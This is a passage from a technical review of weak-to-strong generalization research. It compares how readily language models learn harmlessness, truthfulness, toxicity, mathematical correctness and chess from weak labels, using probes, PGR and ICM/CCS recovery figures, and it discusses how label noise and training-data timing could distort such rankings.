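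The earliest versions did worse than their supervisors, but later ones overtook them, improved for a while and then levelled off. A linear probe's accuracy on each version correlated closely with how well that version did with weak labels, accounting for about 90% of the variation for Pythia on harmlessness. Probe accuracy was also a better predictor of this than the model's overall loss at predicting text.

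This is stronger evidence for probes as a measure of salience than the averages in the previous section. But the students were linear classifiers too, so the probe was predicting the result of training very similar to its own. The comparison is also between stages of one model, and many of its abilities improve together during pretraining. Yao and colleagues did not test mathematics or coding, so they could not check whether harmlessness becomes learnable from weak labels earlier or later than a capability trait. Measuring when each trait becomes learnable would be a useful way to rank them.

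Their theory gives a reason why the ranking might not matter beyond that point. It treats a concept as a single direction in the input and assumes that pretraining finds a direction close to it. If the student starts close enough, training pulls it towards the true direction, up to a squared distance of at most

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ is an upper limit on the bias in the supervisor's labels, μ is how strongly training pulls the student back to the true direction, and δG reflects the noise in each training step. The student's starting distance doesn't appear. In this model, a trait has to be salient enough to pass a threshold, and then the supervisor's errors and the shape of the task determine how well the student does. Two traits that pass the threshold could therefore have quite different PGRs for reasons unrelated to salience.

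The guarantee applies only to students that start very close to the truth. In the three cases that Yao and colleagues worked out, the limit ranged from 0.6° to 6.1°. In simulations, students succeeded from as far away as about 50°.

### The traits side by side

The next table collects results for five traits from this section and earlier ones. A cell is empty if these studies did not test that combination or reported no comparable result.

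| Measure | Toxicity | Harmlessness | Truthfulness | Mathematical correctness | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples a probe needs | | 22 for half its gain | 10 per dataset | | |
| Fine-tuning needed | | | | 4,358 bits to reach 72% | |
| Prompting | | Correct labels add under 1 point to random ones | Random labels add 13 points to no examples | Correct labels add 7 points to random ones | Many puzzles solved with no examples |
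| Recovery with ICM | | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.96 | |
| Recovery with CCS | | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.60 | |
| Contests | Matches or beats explicitness | | Loses to political leaning | Loses over 10 points to a professor's answer | |
| SAE prominence | | | | | |
| PGR with weak labels | 0.63 | 0.56 to 1.46 | | | Near 0 to over 0.4 |

Recovery is again the share of the possible improvement over guessing. The recovery figures for harmlessness come from Alpaca, where the trait is helpfulness and harmlessness combined. Researchers have found SAE features for several of these traits but have not ranked them on a common scale, so the row for SAE features is empty.

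Only the prompting and recovery rows cover harmlessness, truthfulness and mathematical correctness together, and the prompting figures measure different things. The two recovery rows rank the traits in opposite orders, with harmlessness first under ICM and last under CCS, even though the datasets and comparison labels are the same. One reason may be that only ICM can use the concept's name to tell true from false, which may help most with traits people discuss by name, such as harmlessness.

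The other rows help little in ranking the traits. Each contest tests a trait against only one rival, and the rivals differ from trait to trait. Mathematical correctness might also lose to political leaning if a dataset made them compete. The PGR row combines results from GPT-2 models, GPT-4 models and Llama assistants, and has no figures for truthfulness or mathematics.

### What could distort a ranking

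Label errors are probably more common for safety traits, and they affect the measures differently. Suppose a share e of the test labels are wrong at random in a yes-or-no task. The measured accuracy is then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

In the example from the first section, the supervisor was right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, the researcher measures 56%, 65% and 68% instead. All the accuracies fall, so the trait looks harder. The PGR is still 9/12, or 0.75, but chance differences affect it more because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling has shrunk from 20 points to 12.

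Errors in the golden training labels can instead make the ceiling model less accurate, which leaves a smaller gap to recover. If the ceiling in the example dropped to 74% while the student stayed at 75%, the PGR would be 15/14, or about 107%. This may partly explain why several harmlessness results for Llama exceed 100%. A high PGR for a contested trait can therefore come from poor golden labels as well as from high salience.

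Wen and colleagues tested mathematics on a smaller model than the other traits, and this difference in size can also distort a ranking. A fair ranking would use the same model for every trait.

Safety traits such as helpfulness and harmlessness may also be more salient in newer base models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, web text has included many conversations with assistants, including refusals of harmful requests. A base model trained on this text can learn how developers want an assistant to behave without being trained as one. The same text would do little to make chess more salient.

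The results for Pythia suggest that harmlessness does not depend entirely on these conversations. Pythia's training text dates from 2020, yet its later versions could learn harmlessness from weak labels. Researchers still don't know how much the conversations add, but they could find out by comparing base models of similar ability trained on text from before and after 2022.

Most of the table is about recognizing a trait, but safety depends on what a model does. The exceptions include the toxicity experiment by Ye and colleagues, which rated text the models wrote, and the comparison of the two Claude assistants. The fine-tuning figure for mathematics also measures performance, because the model had to solve problems rather than judge solutions.

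A model that can identify a correct proof but can't write one lacks a capability, which better training or a larger model may supply. The gap between recognizing and doing is different for a safety trait such as avoiding toxic text, because a model that can identify toxic text but still writes it already has the information it needs to avoid it.
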